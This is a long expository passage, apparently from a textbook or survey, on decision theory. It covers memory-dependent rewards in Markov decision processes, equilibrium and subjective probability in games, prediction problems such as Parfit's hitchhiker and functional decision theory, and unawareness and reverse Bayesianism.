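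Most preferences need less memory. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the minimum memory needed for problems with a fixed end date. Two histories can share a state if they leave the world in the same condition, the agent is indifferent between them under any plan that might follow both, and this remains true after any further step. Suppose the landowner wants exactly five crops in ten years. After nine years there are 512 possible records, but the agent needs to distinguish only three cases: the grower has cropped four times and should crop again, has cropped five times and should rest, or has already failed. Pitis had grouped histories similarly, and noted that a problem without an end date may need uncountably many groups even if the world has only a few states.

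A Markov decision process can formally represent these preferences, but whether the representation is usable depends on how much memory it needs. Extra memory also makes the theory harder to test. If the state includes the whole past, every preference that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms has a suitable reward, so the fifth axiom rules nothing out. The axiom constrains preferences only once we have fixed what the agent observes.

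Memory can be necessary even when each of an agent's aims is simple. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of someone who can either work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two aims together gives these values.

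| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the choice looks the same, so someone who decides afresh each day keeps playing and ends up with the worst plan in the table. To carry out the best plan, they have to remember that they have already had their day of play.

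Pitis proves that this problem is general. If several aims have different discount factors, no combined ranking can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, be dynamically consistent in the original states, and rank two options equally whenever they are equal under every aim. Adding one number for each aim to the state is enough to fix this. In the example, these numbers can be the two aims' current weights. By the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9, so playing is worth 0.25 and working 0.27, and the person works from then on.

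### Goals that memory cannot repair

Memory doesn't help if preferences violate one of the four original axioms. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of being killed to at most 1% a day. Foraging in the open yields 10 units of food with a 2% risk, and foraging under cover yields 4 units with no risk. The animal prefers cover because the risk in the open exceeds its limit. But if it tosses a coin each morning to choose, it gets 7 units on average with a 1% risk, which is within the limit and better than always staying under cover.

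This violates independence. The animal prefers cover to the open, so it should also prefer a coin toss that gives cover either way to a coin toss between the open and cover. Remembering past days does not change this, because the limit applies to a probability, not to anything that has happened. Subtracting a fixed penalty for risk does not reproduce the animal's preferences either. With a penalty of 3 units of food for each 1% of risk, foraging in the open is worth 10 − 6 = 4, the same as cover and the coin toss. The animal is then as willing to forage in the open every day as it is to toss the coin. With any other penalty, it strictly prefers one of the two places to the toss.

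Bowling and his co-authors use goals with such limits to show what their axioms exclude. This counts against the axioms only if we think such goals are reasonable. An animal with this goal is like the mother who would rather toss a coin than simply give either child the treat, since both care about chances as well as results. Someone who sets a limit on risk may also just be using a convenient rule because they don't know how much food a given risk is worth.

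*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) keeps independence but applies it only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomising. An agent can then value variety in its own acts, as the designers of many learning programs want it to. Other researchers give up the ordinary sum of rewards. Abel and Ho list several ways of specifying goals that can express more than Markov rewards, including limits, average rewards and a logic for statements about time such as "never crop two years running". Markov rewards are attractive mainly because they let an agent compute the best plan one step at a time. According to Abel and Ho, several of the more expressive methods keep this advantage, but a lexical ranking of goals does not.

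### Learning that never finishes

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, make the deeper objection that their field has a standard model of the environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. Researchers treat the agent only as whatever produces a solution, and they tend to treat learning as a search for this solution, which ends when the agent finds it. In the soil example, a grower who knows to crop rich soil and rest poor soil has nothing left to learn. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would prefer to study learning as adaptation, which can go on indefinitely. Their third "dogma" is the reward hypothesis, and they ask only that researchers recognise what it rules out. Completeness, for instance, rules out agents that cannot compare happiness with justice.

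A defender can reply that the best plan may itself include learning. Suppose the soil is poor and the grower does not know whether resting will restore it. Resting always works on some fields and never works on others, and the grower thinks the two are equally likely. Cropping every year is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. The grower could instead rest the field once to find out. If the soil recovers, the grower can alternate cropping and resting from then on, and the whole plan is worth 47.4. If it doesn't, the grower has lost a year and crops every year after that, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36. The experiment is worth 0.5 × 47.4 + 0.5 × 36 = 41.7, which is more than 40, so the grower should try it.

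We can represent this as a Markov decision process by including the grower's beliefs in the state. Haskell describes such belief states as the classic way to restore the Markov property when an agent cannot observe everything that matters. If the grower thinks there is only a 30% chance that resting works, the experiment is worth 39.4, so the best plan is to crop every year without learning whether resting works.

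An optimal agent also doesn't have to stop learning. If a field's response to resting changes from time to time, old evidence goes out of date, and the best plan may include new tests forever. The complaint about learning as a search for a solution is a fair criticism of many research projects, but not of what the model can represent. This reply has a limit, though, since the grower could plan the experiment only because both possibilities were already in the model.

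In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) concentrate on this limit, arguing that adaptation has two parts. One improves performance at a known task, and the other produces new ways of living without aiming at any particular result. Their model for the second is *novelty search*, a family of algorithms that look for behaviour unlike anything tried before instead of scoring behaviour against a goal. In some versions, a candidate only has to be good enough to survive. Organisms also find new niches, and by changing their surroundings they change what counts as a good way to live.

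Hamidi and Deacon conclude that two of the axioms, independence and completeness, fail for living things. They argue against independence using goals like the foraging animal's, since an animal must keep its body within lethal limits as well as maximise quantities. They argue against completeness on the grounds that evolution produces organisms that nobody can rank on a single scale, such as grass and grasshoppers. This second argument is weaker, because an individual grasshopper could have complete preferences even though nobody can rank it against grass. To link evolution to individual preferences, Hamidi and Deacon appeal to still-speculative theories in which patterns of brain activity compete and reproduce within a single lifetime.

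They also ask where rewards come from. Engineers supply them for machines. In animals, rewards may come from the need to keep conditions such as temperature and acidity within safe bounds, which evolution presumably set. But evolution requires things that already maintain and copy themselves. Hamidi and Deacon trace these back to *autogenesis*, a hypothetical process in which two chemical reactions keep each other going. One produces catalysts and the other forms a container that holds them together. Either reaction alone would use up its materials and stop. They say that autogenesis is a necessary part of a theory of agency but not enough to explain human agents.

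All this might explain why there are agents at all, which decision theory does not explain. But the objection was that decision theory cannot represent certain decisions, and a model can represent a grower's choices correctly without explaining how growers came to want anything.

### How people handle delayed feedback

People often fail to find a simple plan even when one would work well. The best-known evidence is the beer distribution game, which John Sterman of MIT analysed in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Four players run a supply chain consisting of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain or, for the factory, how much to brew. Orders and deliveries both take time, so beer arrives about four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has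 run out. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50 and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The players may not discuss their decisions, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight cases a week after that. Sterman analysed eleven 36-week games, with 44 players in total, and compared the players' costs with those of a simple ordering rule whose settings he had chosen to keep costs low.

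| Position | Average cost | Cost with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | $380 | $54 |
| Whole team | $2,028 | $204 |

The teams' costs were about ten times as high as necessary. Typically, players ran short of beer and ordered more, then ordered still more when it did not arrive. Then everything arrived at once, and they spent weeks with huge stocks and hardly ordered at all. Sterman estimated that players accounted for only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. In Markov decision process terms, they left most of one important quantity out of the state. Afterwards, many blamed their customers and guessed that demand had gone up and down, when it had changed only once.

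Later experiments made the game easier. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, told players in advance how demand would vary. Orders still fluctuated more at each step up the chain, and players still neglected beer that was on its way. Letting everyone see the whole chain's stocks reduced the fluctuations but did not eliminate them. Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, kept demand constant and told the players so, but orders still fluctuated. They became much steadier when computers following a known rule took over the other three positions, so part of the difficulty was that players could not rely on one another to order sensibly.

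## Decisions that depend on other deciders

In the beer game, each player's best order depended on what the other players were going to order. The simplest way to represent another person's choice is to treat it as a state of nature. Suppose a neighbour may plant the same new crop as the grower. If the neighbour plants, the price falls and a success pays the grower 30 instead of 100, while a failure still costs 60. The soil suits the crop with probability 0.5, so planting is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 60 = −15 if the neighbour plants and 20 if not. If q is the grower's probability that the neighbour plants, planting is worth

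20(1 − q) − 15q = 20 − 35q.

Not planting is worth 0, so the grower should plant if q is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

This calculation gives the best reply to a given q, but not q itself. The grower could use past harvests to judge the soil, but the neighbour's choice is harder to predict because it depends on what the neighbour expects the grower to do. Suppose the neighbour has similar land and faces the same decision. The table lists the grower's payoff first.

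| | Neighbour plants | Neighbour does not plant |
|---|---|---|
| Grower plants | −15, −15 | 20, 0 |
| Grower does not plant | 0, 20 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. This game has three. In one, only the grower plants, and in another, only the neighbour does. In the third, each plants with probability 4/7, which makes the other indifferent between planting and not. Both plant at once about a third of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0, the same as from leaving the field empty. The definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one of the three over the others.

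It is also unclear why players should expect an equilibrium at all. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, notes that this is puzzling even if a game has only one. The grower has a reason to plant if the neighbour won't, and the neighbour has a reason not to plant if the grower will. Each choice supports the other, but this does not show that either player should expect the equilibrium in the first place.

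### What the neighbour's rationality tells the grower

One response is that the grower needs only a probability, as in any other decision. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, explored what follows from this. The number of players no longer matters much, nor does it matter whether one player's gain is the other's loss. Whether the players meet repeatedly matters more, presumably because earlier rounds are evidence about later ones. Kadane and Larkey suggested getting the probabilities from fields such as cognitive psychology rather than game theory. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* explains that, on their view, whether the other players are rational is an empirical question, just like what they want.

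John Harsanyi, who had done much to bring subjective probability into game theory, objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this throws away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Game theory works out what follows from that information. He added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

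The value of this information depends on the game. Suppose the neighbour has better machinery, so planting is worth at least 10 to the neighbour whatever the grower does. A grower who knows this, and knows that the neighbour is rational, should set q at 1 and leave the field empty. A grower who knows only that 30% of local farmers try new crops would calculate an expected payoff of 20 − 35 × 0.3 = 9.5, plant, and lose 15 on average.

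But in the original game, knowing that the neighbour is rational doesn't help the grower predict whether the neighbour will plant. It is rational for the neighbour to plant if he thinks the grower will probably stay out, and to stay out if he thinks the grower will probably plant. Both expectations are compatible with the grower being rational too, so the grower can't rule out any value of q. Kadane and Larkey could also accept the conclusion about the machinery, since a neighbour's rationality is evidence like any other. They disagree with Harsanyi instead about whether players should expect an equilibrium when rationality alone does not lead to one.

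Aumann tried to derive equilibrium from subjective probability. His result uses *correlated equilibrium*, a broader notion than Nash's. A random process selects a suggested act for each player, and nobody gains by ignoring their suggestion if the others follow theirs. For example, the grower and the neighbour could toss a coin to decide who plants. Each then expects 10, and neither has a reason to ignore the result.

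The suggestions can also be private. In Aumann's example, two players can each yield or dare. If both yield, each gets 6. If one yields and the other dares, they get 2 and 7, and if both dare, they get nothing. In the Nash equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each expects about 4.67. They can do better if one of the three combinations in which somebody yields is picked at random, each with probability 1/3, and each player is told only their own part. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding is worth 4 on average and daring 3.5. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, and so gets 7 by daring instead of 6 by yielding. Both therefore follow their suggestions, and each expects 5.

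Real players rarely have such a device, but Aumann proved that their choices still form a correlated equilibrium under two conditions. In his model, a state describes everything that any player might be uncertain about, including every player's choice. The first condition is that each player maximises expected utility in every state, given what they know there. The second is that the players have a *common prior*, meaning that they would all assign the same probabilities to the states before receiving any private information.

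Savage's states do not include the agent's own choice, and including it may seem to take away the agent's freedom. Aumann replies that the model describes the view of an outside observer, who does not know what the players will want to do.

Aumann's result depends heavily on the common prior. He defends this assumption by arguing that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He points out that we ask experts how likely things are, but not what our tastes should be. Without a common prior, very little follows. In one of his examples, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and the best play gives them 1 and −1. If their priors differ, both can be rational and each can expect to win 3.

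Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, objects that Savage's axioms give no reason to expect such agreement. The correct probability for the grower depends on what the neighbour will do, and therefore on the neighbour's probabilities. Even if there were a rational method for choosing a prior, the grower should use it only if the neighbour is likely to use it too. A shared culture might supply a common prior. If everyone in the valley knows that the older farm always tries new crops first, both growers know what to expect. But that knowledge is particular to the valley and does not follow from the theory of rational choice. Lecouteux, in *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players*, goes further and argues that the priors are a mathematical artefact. In his view, the theory really describes players committed to equilibrium from the start.

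Aumann returned to the question with Jacques Drèze in *When all is said and done, how should you play* (2005), where they complain that players can't learn from equilibrium theories how to play or what to expect. In *Rational Expectations in Games* (2008), they define a *game situation* as a game together with the players' beliefs about one another. They call a player's expected payoff rational if it could arise from beliefs that include a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

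If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only one expectation is rational for each player, but other games can have many. To find them all, Aumann and Drèze list each of the player's strategies twice and look at the correlated equilibria of this *doubled game*. Listing a strategy twice allows for a player who might choose it with good prospects or with poor ones. *Towards a Characterization of Rational Expectations* (Arieli, 2008) works out the rational expectations from the payoffs alone for one class of games.

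In the planting game, every expectation from 0 to 20 is rational. The grower can't rationally expect less than 0, because not planting guarantees 0, or more than 20, the payoff from planting alone. Each value in between is rational for some q. *Game Theory Game Situations and Rational Expectations* adds that this account does not explain how players might learn the probabilities. The grower therefore has to find q some other way.

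### Bets that change the game

Savage would have measured the grower's beliefs by offering bets. Suppose someone offers to pay the grower 50 if the grower leaves the field empty and the neighbour plants. A neighbour who hears about the offer has reason to expect the grower to leave the field empty, and so has reason to plant. The offer may therefore change the probability it was meant to measure, which a bet on the soil would not do. *Assessing Strategic Risk* (Aumann and Drèze, 2005) makes this objection to applying the standard derivation of subjective probabilities to games.

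Aumann and Drèze show that the game can also change under an obvious remedy, which is to give the player a side bet on top of the usual payoff without taking away any option. In their example, Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right. The side bets give Row an extra 8 if Column plays left, and Column an extra 8 if Row plays top.

| Choices | Payoffs without side bets | Payoffs with both side bets |
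|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 1, 1 | 9, 9 |
| Top, right | 0, 0 | 0, 8 |
| Bottom, left | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Bottom, right | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

The bets do not change anyone's best reply. If Column plays left, for instance, Row gets the extra 8 from either act, so top is still better by 1. But without the bets we would expect both players to aim for 7 each, and with them they could get 9 each by playing top and left. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's well-known theory of how players choose among equilibria selects bottom and right without the bets, but top and left with them.

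Keeping the bet secret does not solve the problem. If Column thinks Row might have a secret bet, that suspicion alone changes the game. If Column is certain that there is no bet, that certainty is false, and Aumann and Drèze doubt that a theory of what players know can be based on false certainty.

Savage's theorem adds to the problem because it requires the grower to rank every act, meaning every function from states to outcomes. One such act pays a million if the neighbour with better machinery leaves the field empty. That neighbour will certainly plant, so q is 1 and the act should be worth nothing. But a grower who really had this act available would offer the neighbour half the million to leave the field empty, and a rational neighbour would accept. To rank the act as the theorem requires, the grower has to imagine a neighbour who plants regardless of any offer and so is as unresponsive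 as the weather. The game, however, assumes a neighbour who responds to the grower's options.

Aumann and Drèze avoid this by requiring fewer preferences. The player ranks only their actual strategies, the possible outcomes, and lotteries over these. Suppose the grower is indifferent between planting and a lottery that yields 20 with probability 0.6 and −15 otherwise. The lottery is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 15 = 6. Planting is worth 20 − 35q, so q must be 0.4, and we can infer this without offering the grower a bet on the neighbour.

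They prove that this works in general if the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and the player prefers one lottery to another when it gives a better result whatever the opponent does. Some utility function and some probabilities for the opponent's strategies then represent the ranking. The probabilities need not be unique. If two of the opponent's strategies always lead to the same outcomes, we can divide their total probability between them as we like without changing the value of anything the player ranks.

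Aumann and Drèze acknowledge a drawback of this repair. Savage connected preference to behaviour by saying that someone prefers one act to another if they would choose it when they had to take one of the two. But in a game, removing a player's other options can change what the opponent does. Aumann and Drèze have no fully satisfactory answer to this problem. They treat preferences between strategies as basic, much as physicists treat mass, and require only that the finished theory have observable consequences.

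### Mariotti's impossibility result

The economist Marco Mariotti drew a more radical conclusion in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality* (1995). He proved that two of Savage's less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, are incompatible with some elementary principles of game theory. He attributed the result to a deeper conflict between strategic reasoning and the whole framework of states and acts.

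A small game shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose a grower plants wheat, barley or oats while a grain dealer decides whether to buy in the north, east or south without knowing the grower's choice. The grower's payoff is listed first.

| | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Barley | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Oats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The argument needs four assumptions, two about preferences and two about games.

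1. *Ordering.* The grower's preferences among the crops are complete and transitive.
2. *Preference as choice.* The grower prefers one crop to another if the grower would plant it when only those two were available.
3. *Dominance.* Nobody chooses an act if another available act pays them more whatever the other player does.
4. *Knowledge.* The grower knows the payoffs and knows that the dealer obeys dominance.

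We can now work out the grower's preferences from three smaller games.

- If only wheat and barley are available, the dealer does better in the north than in the south with either crop. The grower can therefore rule out the south. Wheat pays more than barley in both of the other places, so the grower plants wheat.
- If only barley and oats are available, the dealer does better in the east than in the north with either crop. Barley pays more than oats in both the east and the south, so the grower plants barley.
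- If only oats and wheat are available, the dealer does better in the south than in the east with either crop. Oats pay more than wheat in both the north and the south, so the grower plants oats.

The grower prefers wheat to barley, barley to oats, and oats to wheat, which violates the assumption that preferences form an ordering. Yet the grower has reasoned correctly each time. Removing a crop changes where the dealer will go, so the grower makes the three choices in different circumstances.

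At least one principle must be given up, and few people would give up the principle that rational players avoid dominated acts. Mariotti proposed, in a passage that Aumann and Drèze quote, that "a divorce is required between game theory and individual decision theory". In a later article, *Decisions in games* (1997), he doubts that Savage's axioms can justify using subjective probability in games, and maintains that other foundations are at least as convincing.

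This goes further than the crop example requires, since we can also avoid the contradiction by giving up the second assumption. A grower with a settled opinion about where the dealer will go in the full game can rank the three crops consistently. If all three places are equally likely, for instance, each crop is worth 2. But we lose Savage's way of discovering the ranking, because we can't take a crop away and assume that the dealer will act as before.

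### Two ways to keep Savage's framework

Peter Hammond's argument for expected utility required agents to face every possible decision tree. This made it particularly hard to apply to games, because if changing a player's options changes what the others do, he could not vary the tree and treat their behaviour as fixed. *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, by Hammond, adopts a solution from the economist Pierpaolo Battigalli.

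Suppose the grower has a copy with the same beliefs and values but no land. The copy can bet on what the neighbour will plant, but its actions don't affect the neighbour or the grower. We can therefore offer the copy any bets we like without changing the game, so Hammond's earlier argument applies and the copy must maximise expected utility with some value of q. One of the decisions we can offer the copy has the same possible results as the grower's. Hammond's consequentialism requires them to choose alike, so the grower must also maximise expected utility with the same q.

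The copy also removes the cycle among the crops. We can ask it to choose between wheat and barley while the dealer still faces a grower with all three crops, so the dealer has no reason to behave differently. But Hammond's theory gives every state a probability above zero, so before we apply it, we must remove acts that a rational opponent would never choose, such as leaving the field empty if the neighbour has better machinery.

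The copy is still imaginary, so it does not make the grower's beliefs any easier to observe. Its beliefs may also be a poor guide if the grower thinks the neighbour reasons in exactly the same way. The grower may then treat their own decision to plant as a sign that the neighbour will plant too, but the copy has no field and makes no such decision. Evidential and causal decision theorists would disagree about whether this difference should affect the grower's choice.

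In *Savage games*, Grant, Meneghel and Tourky (2016) define states that cover only what is uncertain before anyone acts, and strategies that assign an act to each state. They do not try to derive beliefs about opponents. They illustrate the theory by adding a second person to Savage's omelet example. Leonard has broken five good eggs into a bowl when the doorbell rings. His flatmate Jimmie takes over the cooking and must decide whether to break the sixth egg into the bowl or into a saucer. The caller is either the landlord or Jane, whom Leonard may invite to share the omelet. Leonard doesn't know whether Jimmie is happy about his romance with Jane or envious of it.

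The egg, the caller and Jimmie's feelings each have two possibilities, so there are 2³ = 8 states. Jimmie knows only his own feelings, so he has four strategies, such as using the saucer if he is happy and the bowl if he is envious. Leonard knows only who is at the door and would never invite the landlord, so he has two. That makes eight pairs of strategies, and each man has preferences among them. In an equilibrium, neither man would prefer to change his own strategy while the other's stays the same.

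To check this, we only need to know how Leonard compares his two strategies while Jimmie's strategy is fixed. Leonard might be glad if Jimmie used the saucer, but this cannot guide Leonard's choice because Jimmie decides whether to use it. The theory therefore does not require Leonard's ranking of Jimmie's strategies, nor does it require probabilities or numerical payoffs. Grant and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if preferences satisfy versions of the sure-thing principle and of Savage's condition about improbable events, plus some further assumptions.

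These games show that much of Savage's framework can survive with more than one decider. But they assume equilibrium, whereas Savage derived beliefs from preferences. Grant and colleagues say they do not aim to explain how players form beliefs about one another or how anyone could observe the players' preferences. In the planting game, their approach still allows either neighbour to be the one who plants.

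### When others can predict a plan

So far, players have chosen without knowing what the others would do, but sometimes one person can predict a player's behaviour and act on the prediction first. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case, now called *Parfit's hitchhiker*, in 1984. Someone whose car has broken down in the desert at night promises a stranger a reward for driving them home. The stranger can tell whether the promise is sincere. Once home, the rescued person has nothing to gain by paying.

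Suppose getting home is worth 1,000 and paying the reward costs 100. The driver helps only people he expects to pay, and his predictions are correct 90% of the time.

| Plan | Chance of rescue | Value if rescued | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after being rescued | 0.9 | 900 | 810 |
| Refuse after being rescued | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

Planning to pay is better if the driver predicts correctly more than about 53% of the time. But once the hitchhiker is home, refusing is worth 1,000 and paying only 900. A hitchhiker who would decide afresh at that point would refuse, so the driver will probably foresee this and leave them in the desert. Like Ulysses, a hitchhiker who understands the problem would want to be bound, and would pay up to 710 for a device that forced them to keep the promise.

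The hitchhiker's payoff depends on their plan as well as their acts. A hitchhiker left in the desert never pays or refuses, but was left there because of what they would have done. Savage's theory can represent this if the rows of the table are plans and the states specify how the driver would respond to each plan. This restores act-state independence. Backward induction fails because changing the choice of whether to pay at home also changes the chance of getting there. An ordinary Markov decision process also fails unless its state records what the hitchhiker would do at home, because the driver's response otherwise depends on something other than the current state and act.

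Frahm (2015) gives a purer example in *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality*. An all-knowing being tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the being appears as an angel and offers a person $1 million for choosing an honest life, but pays only if the person would also have chosen honesty on tails. If it lands tails, the being appears as a demon and offers $1 million for choosing a dishonest life, but pays only if the person would also have chosen dishonesty on heads.

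| Plan | Heads (angel) | Tails (demon) | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest either way | $1 million | 0 | $500,000 |
| Dishonest either way | 0 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Honest with the angel, dishonest with the demon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonest with the angel, honest with the demon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Decision theorists usually take for granted that what an agent gets after learning one thing does not depend on what it would have chosen after learning another. Frahm illustrates this condition with an example in which someone who gives each visitor what it wants gets nothing.

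Preferences over states of the world can therefore represent these problems, but representing them doesn't settle whether the hitchhiker should pay. In the desert, everyone can agree that paying is the better plan. Once the hitchhiker is home, causal decision theory recommends refusing, because paying can no longer affect the rescue, while two newer theories recommend paying.

An agent that uses *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, finds the plan that was best according to the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and then follows that plan. This resembles resolute choice, except that the agent need not have adopted the plan earlier. A hitchhiker who never thought about the reward until they got home would still pay, because paying is part of the plan that was best at the start.

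*Functional decision theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reaches similar conclusions by different reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would happen if functional decision theory itself recommended a certain act, whereas a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if the agent performed it. The hitchhiker should pay, because if the theory recommended refusing to pay, the driver would probably have predicted that a hitchhiker who follows the theory would refuse, and would have driven on.

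*On Functional Decision Theory*, a later critique by the philosopher who reviewed their paper for a journal, focuses on cases where the prediction has already led to a bad outcome for the agent. Suppose a blackmailer will reveal a ruinous secret unless the victim pays $1. The blackmailer predicts very accurately who will pay, and the victim will never face a similar threat again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. The reviewer calls this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. But the reviewer admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would accept.

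Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. According to the reviewer, this depends on how we measure success. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do better, but over a lifetime those who refuse may do better because they face fewer threats. Similarly, among hitchhikers who have reached home, those who refuse to pay are 100 better off, but far fewer of them get there. We could always imagine an environment that punishes followers of functional decision theory, and an engineer who wanted an agent to succeed there would not build one that follows it.

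The recommendations of functional decision theory can also depend on more than the agent's own dispositions. In the reviewer's example, someone is deciding whether to have children, which they know would make their life miserable. They think their father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended not having children, this person would probably never have been born. Since they prefer a miserable life to never existing, the theory recommends having children, although their choice cannot affect whether they were born.

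Functional decision theory also relies on suppositions that may be contradictory, because what it recommends in a given problem is a mathematical fact. If it recommends paying, supposing that it recommends refusing is like supposing that 7 is even. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction, so the driver would both leave and stop. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no complete account of how to reason from such a supposition. The reviewer adds that the agent's revised probabilities may no longer be coherent. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares cannot simply borrow Joyce's representation theorem for causal decision theory, though they claim they can.

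The reviewer prefers to keep causal decision theory and change what the agent cares about. Suppose two identical prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Whatever the other does, a selfish prisoner does better by confessing. But a prisoner who minds both sentences equally counts two years if both stay silent and ten in every other case, so silence is never worse and may be much better. Similarly, if the hitchhiker minds breaking a promise more than losing 100, they will pay once home under causal decision theory, and the driver can foresee that too.

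This does not work for every prediction problem. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the agent can see whether the million is there before choosing. An agent who cares about money and other people's welfare will still take both boxes. The reviewer accepts this result on the grounds that such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

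## Possibilities the agent has not thought of

Unlike the hitchhiker and the victim of blackmail, who know what might happen to them, a grower who has never heard of blight does not know that it might strike.

### Small worlds and large ones

Savage did not think his theory could cover everything a person might face. He contrasted the proverbs "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first requires an agent to choose a single plan for the rest of its life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since people cannot do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. The second advises leaving most decisions until they arise. He thought there was some truth in both, and meant his theory for *small worlds*, which are situations simple enough for the agent to look before it leaps. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a *large world*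 as one in which some decisions cannot be made before they arise.

Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage needed this restriction. Savage's axioms require only that an agent's choices be consistent. To make them consistent, the agent has to imagine each thing it might learn, ask what it would then believe, and adjust the answers until they fit together. Savage did something like this himself when he revised his own choices after Allais showed him that they broke the axioms. Once the agent has finished, one set of starting probabilities and Bayes' rule reproduce all its adjusted opinions, so the rule is just bookkeeping. The agent can make these adjustments only if it can foresee everything it might learn.

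Scientists can't think of every possibility in advance. Nobody could have expected Newton to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. Scientists also sometimes accept inconsistency for the sake of accurate predictions. Physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, which contradict each other where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain. Binmore compares people who apply Savage's theory everywhere to flat-earthers. The angles of a triangle add up to 180° in a field, but not if the triangle covers a large part of the globe.

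One reply is that every decision has to be made in a simplified world, because nobody can think about everything. Savage made this point himself, and proposed limiting each problem until we can consider the possible consequences of each option before choosing. A physicist choosing this year's experiment can list a few possible results without knowing what physics will look like in a century. But it is hard to know which simplifications are safe. Savage admitted that he had no general criterion for this and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

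Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give conditions under which a small world leads to the same choice as a complete one. Let u₁ be the utility of whatever depends on the things the agent has considered, and u₂ the utility of whatever depends on the rest. Total utility must have the form

u = u₁ + u₂ + k · u₁ · u₂

for some constant k. If k is not 0, the considered and unconsidered uncertainties must also be independent of each other.

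Suppose a storm the grower hasn't considered might destroy a barn. If utility equals money, k is 0 and planting is better by 20 whether or not the barn survives, so the grower can safely ignore the storm. For some cautious growers k is −1, and they can ignore the storm only if it is equally likely on both kinds of soil. No grower can ignore blight in this way, because it changes how much planting itself pays.

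If the conditions hold each time an agent's awareness grows, the agent can look back on its past decisions with its wider awareness and, setting aside any information it received later, still judge that it chose well. But the grower can't easily check the conditions, since they concern things the grower hasn't thought of.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

A grower who has listed two kinds of soil and doesn't know which one the field has faces ordinary uncertainty. Another might suspect that the list is missing something, perhaps because the last few new crops all failed for reasons nobody foresaw. A third might be sure that the list is complete when it isn't.

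The standard model covers only uncertainty about which of the listed states is true. Its probabilities add up to 1 over those states, which leaves no probability for a state the agent hasn't listed. New evidence can't add a state to the list, because Bayes' rule only discards the states that the evidence rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

We can't represent the missing state by giving it a probability of 0 either. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives an event a probability of 0 is certain that it won't happen and would bet everything they own on this. But a grower who has never heard of blight has no opinion about whether there will be blight.

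A gap in the list that the grower does not suspect can't influence the grower's reasoning until someone points it out. The grower then has to decide how to revise the old probabilities. A grower who suspects a gap also has to decide what to do about it beforehand.

### Reverse Bayesianism

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for revising probabilities after an agent discovers a new act or result. They build states from the available acts and their possible results, so that each state specifies a result for every act, like the response states of the irrigated field. With two acts and two results, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third result adds five new states, for a total of 3² = 9. If the agent instead discovers a third act, each old state splits in two, one for each result the new act could have, which gives 2³ = 8 states.

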